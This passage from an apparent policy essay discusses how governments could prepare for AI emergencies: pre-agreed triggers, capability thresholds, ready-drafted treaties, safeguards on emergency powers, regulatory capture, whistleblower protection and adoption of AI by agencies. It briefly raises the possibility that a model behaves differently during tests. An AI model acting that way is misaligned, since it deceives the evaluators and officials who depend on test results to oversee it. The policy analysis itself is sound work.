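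Britain already has a process for testing its emergency preparations. In 2026 the Cabinet Office assessed all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had a separate team challenge the results. However, Britain's official risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, and the risk assessment it is based on leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, which is almost exactly at that two-year limit.

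### Triggers agreed in advance

If-then rules would shorten the lag by settling the response beforehand. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), proposes emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then demand data from a company quickly, restrict a system temporarily and alert other governments.

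For example, a law could require a developer to keep a model inside the company if CAISI found that it could break into a hospital network unaided. Legislators would debate the rule before an emergency, when no company yet knew whether it would be the first to face it. During the emergency, officials would only have to establish that the model had that capability.

Agreeing on whether an AI model has crossed a threshold may be hard. According to Mengesha and colleagues, developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. METR and Anthropic disagreed over an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had written. METR's estimates of time horizons also have such wide ranges that lawyers could argue for months over whether a model had passed an eight-hour limit.

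Thresholds can also become outdated. Winter and Bullock note that SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its advanced R1 system. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but a rule based on the reported cost would have missed the model. Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency update such definitions, which is faster than passing a new law.

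A law could reduce the remaining disputes by naming who decides and matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A borderline test result might lead to an outside inspection, while only clear evidence of danger would stop a release. These rules would not help if a model behaved differently during tests, so incidents and reports from employees should also trigger a response.

### Laws and treaties kept ready

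Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to draft laws and treaties before a crisis, because negotiators will have no time to write them from scratch during one. Their example is hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. An American-led group had drafted limits on them years before governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

A ready-made AI treaty would set its main duties and definitions in advance but let governments choose other parts once they knew what kind of crisis they faced. It would rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. Wilkinson and colleagues also propose giving AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis and forming teams of experts from allied countries to investigate incidents.

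The Kigali example also shows the limits of this approach, since the draft sat for years until enough governments wanted it. A prepared text saves time only after leaders have recognised the problem. It could also be wrong for the crisis that arrives, as Britain's flu plans were for COVID-19.

The most serious objection is that governments may abuse emergency powers. Officials could use a vague AI emergency to punish a company they dislike or take control of a technology that would help them stay in office. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals partly for this reason. They cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime against an American company that had refused its contract terms. Yet they acknowledge that a president might need to take similar steps very quickly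 in a real emergency.

Wilkinson and colleagues would require transparency and limits that courts can enforce. A legislature could add an expiry date, so that a restriction lapsed after perhaps 30 days unless members voted to renew it. Such safeguards are easier to design before a disaster than in the weeks after one, which is when Congress passed the Patriot Act. Even people who fear how a government might use the emergency law therefore have a reason to want it written early.

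### Powers and information gathered early

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid strict rules for now but build up the knowledge, staff and legal authority to impose them if necessary. Developers would report test results and security measures to the government, and outside auditors would check them. Governments would hire more experts than they currently need and keep a reserve of specialists from industry to call on in an emergency.

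Much of this preparation would cost companies little. Winter and Bullock say the reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers, and Winter and Bullock would accept almost any amount. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, the remaining 5% would justify it, given how much could depend on the arrival of transformative AI. But that reasoning would justify almost any proposal, so it doesn't help a government choose among them, and skilled staff would be scarce even with unlimited money.

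People who want stricter rules now can object that the option to regulate later is useful only if someone uses it in time. Early reporting would help officials recognise a danger, and powers already in place would let them decide faster. But waiting until a danger clearly needs regulation could still leave them too little time to act, particularly if AI starts to accelerate its own development.

Capture by industry is a more immediate risk. A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it oversees. AI companies would supply most of the regulator's information, and many of the experts would have worked for them or hope to do so later. The pool of experts is small. Paul Christiano, for example, has worked for both OpenAI and the government. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly, and a government that refused to hire anyone with industry experience would have few people able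 to do the work.

Whistleblowers would give officials a source of information that companies do not control. California's SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but Winter and Bullock note that it covers only those whose jobs involve assessing or managing such risks. They support a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, that would protect anyone who told a suitable agency about a substantial danger, even if the company had broken no law. It would also help to make officials wait a long time before joining companies they had inspected, though this would make officials harder to recruit.

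### Faster adoption of AI in government

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that governments use more AI themselves. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) warned that the US government was falling behind business. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were using little. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out that three administrations in a row have made adoption a priority, so the main difficulty has been carrying it out.

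With better tools, CAISI's parent agency could test new models faster, and the Commerce Department could check automatically whether companies were obeying export controls. Legislators could find contradictions in a bill before voting on it. Falling behind also becomes a bigger disadvantage as AI progress speeds up. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, the models of an agency that is a year behind will have an eighth of the current horizon.

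Vaintrob also fears that agencies that are slow to adopt AI now will rush to adopt it in a crisis, when they have no time for testing. She recommends simplifying purchasing, training staff, modernising government data and preparing teams of outside experts to join agencies in an emergency. The bills citing the wrong statutes that reached the House's drafting office in 2025 and 2026 are a small example of careless adoption.

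The main objection to governments adopting AI is that officials could come to depend on the systems they are supposed to oversee. Vaintrob acknowledges this risk in *The AI Adoption Gap*, but a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the essay needed to discuss the dangers of adoption more thoroughly, starting with dependence on AI. An agency that used one company's model to check that company's safety reports might miss the faults the model was worst at detecting. It would also hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model if doing so would stop its own work.

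Press reports cited by Brookings claimed that the Defense Department had used Anthropic's model Claude, through a contract with Palantir, in the early 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That February, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. The order had nothing to do with a fault in them, but a government might have to stop using a model just as abruptly after discovering that it was unsafe. Agencies would be better placed to make that decision if they had contracts with several suppliers and enough trained staff to continue essential work without AI.
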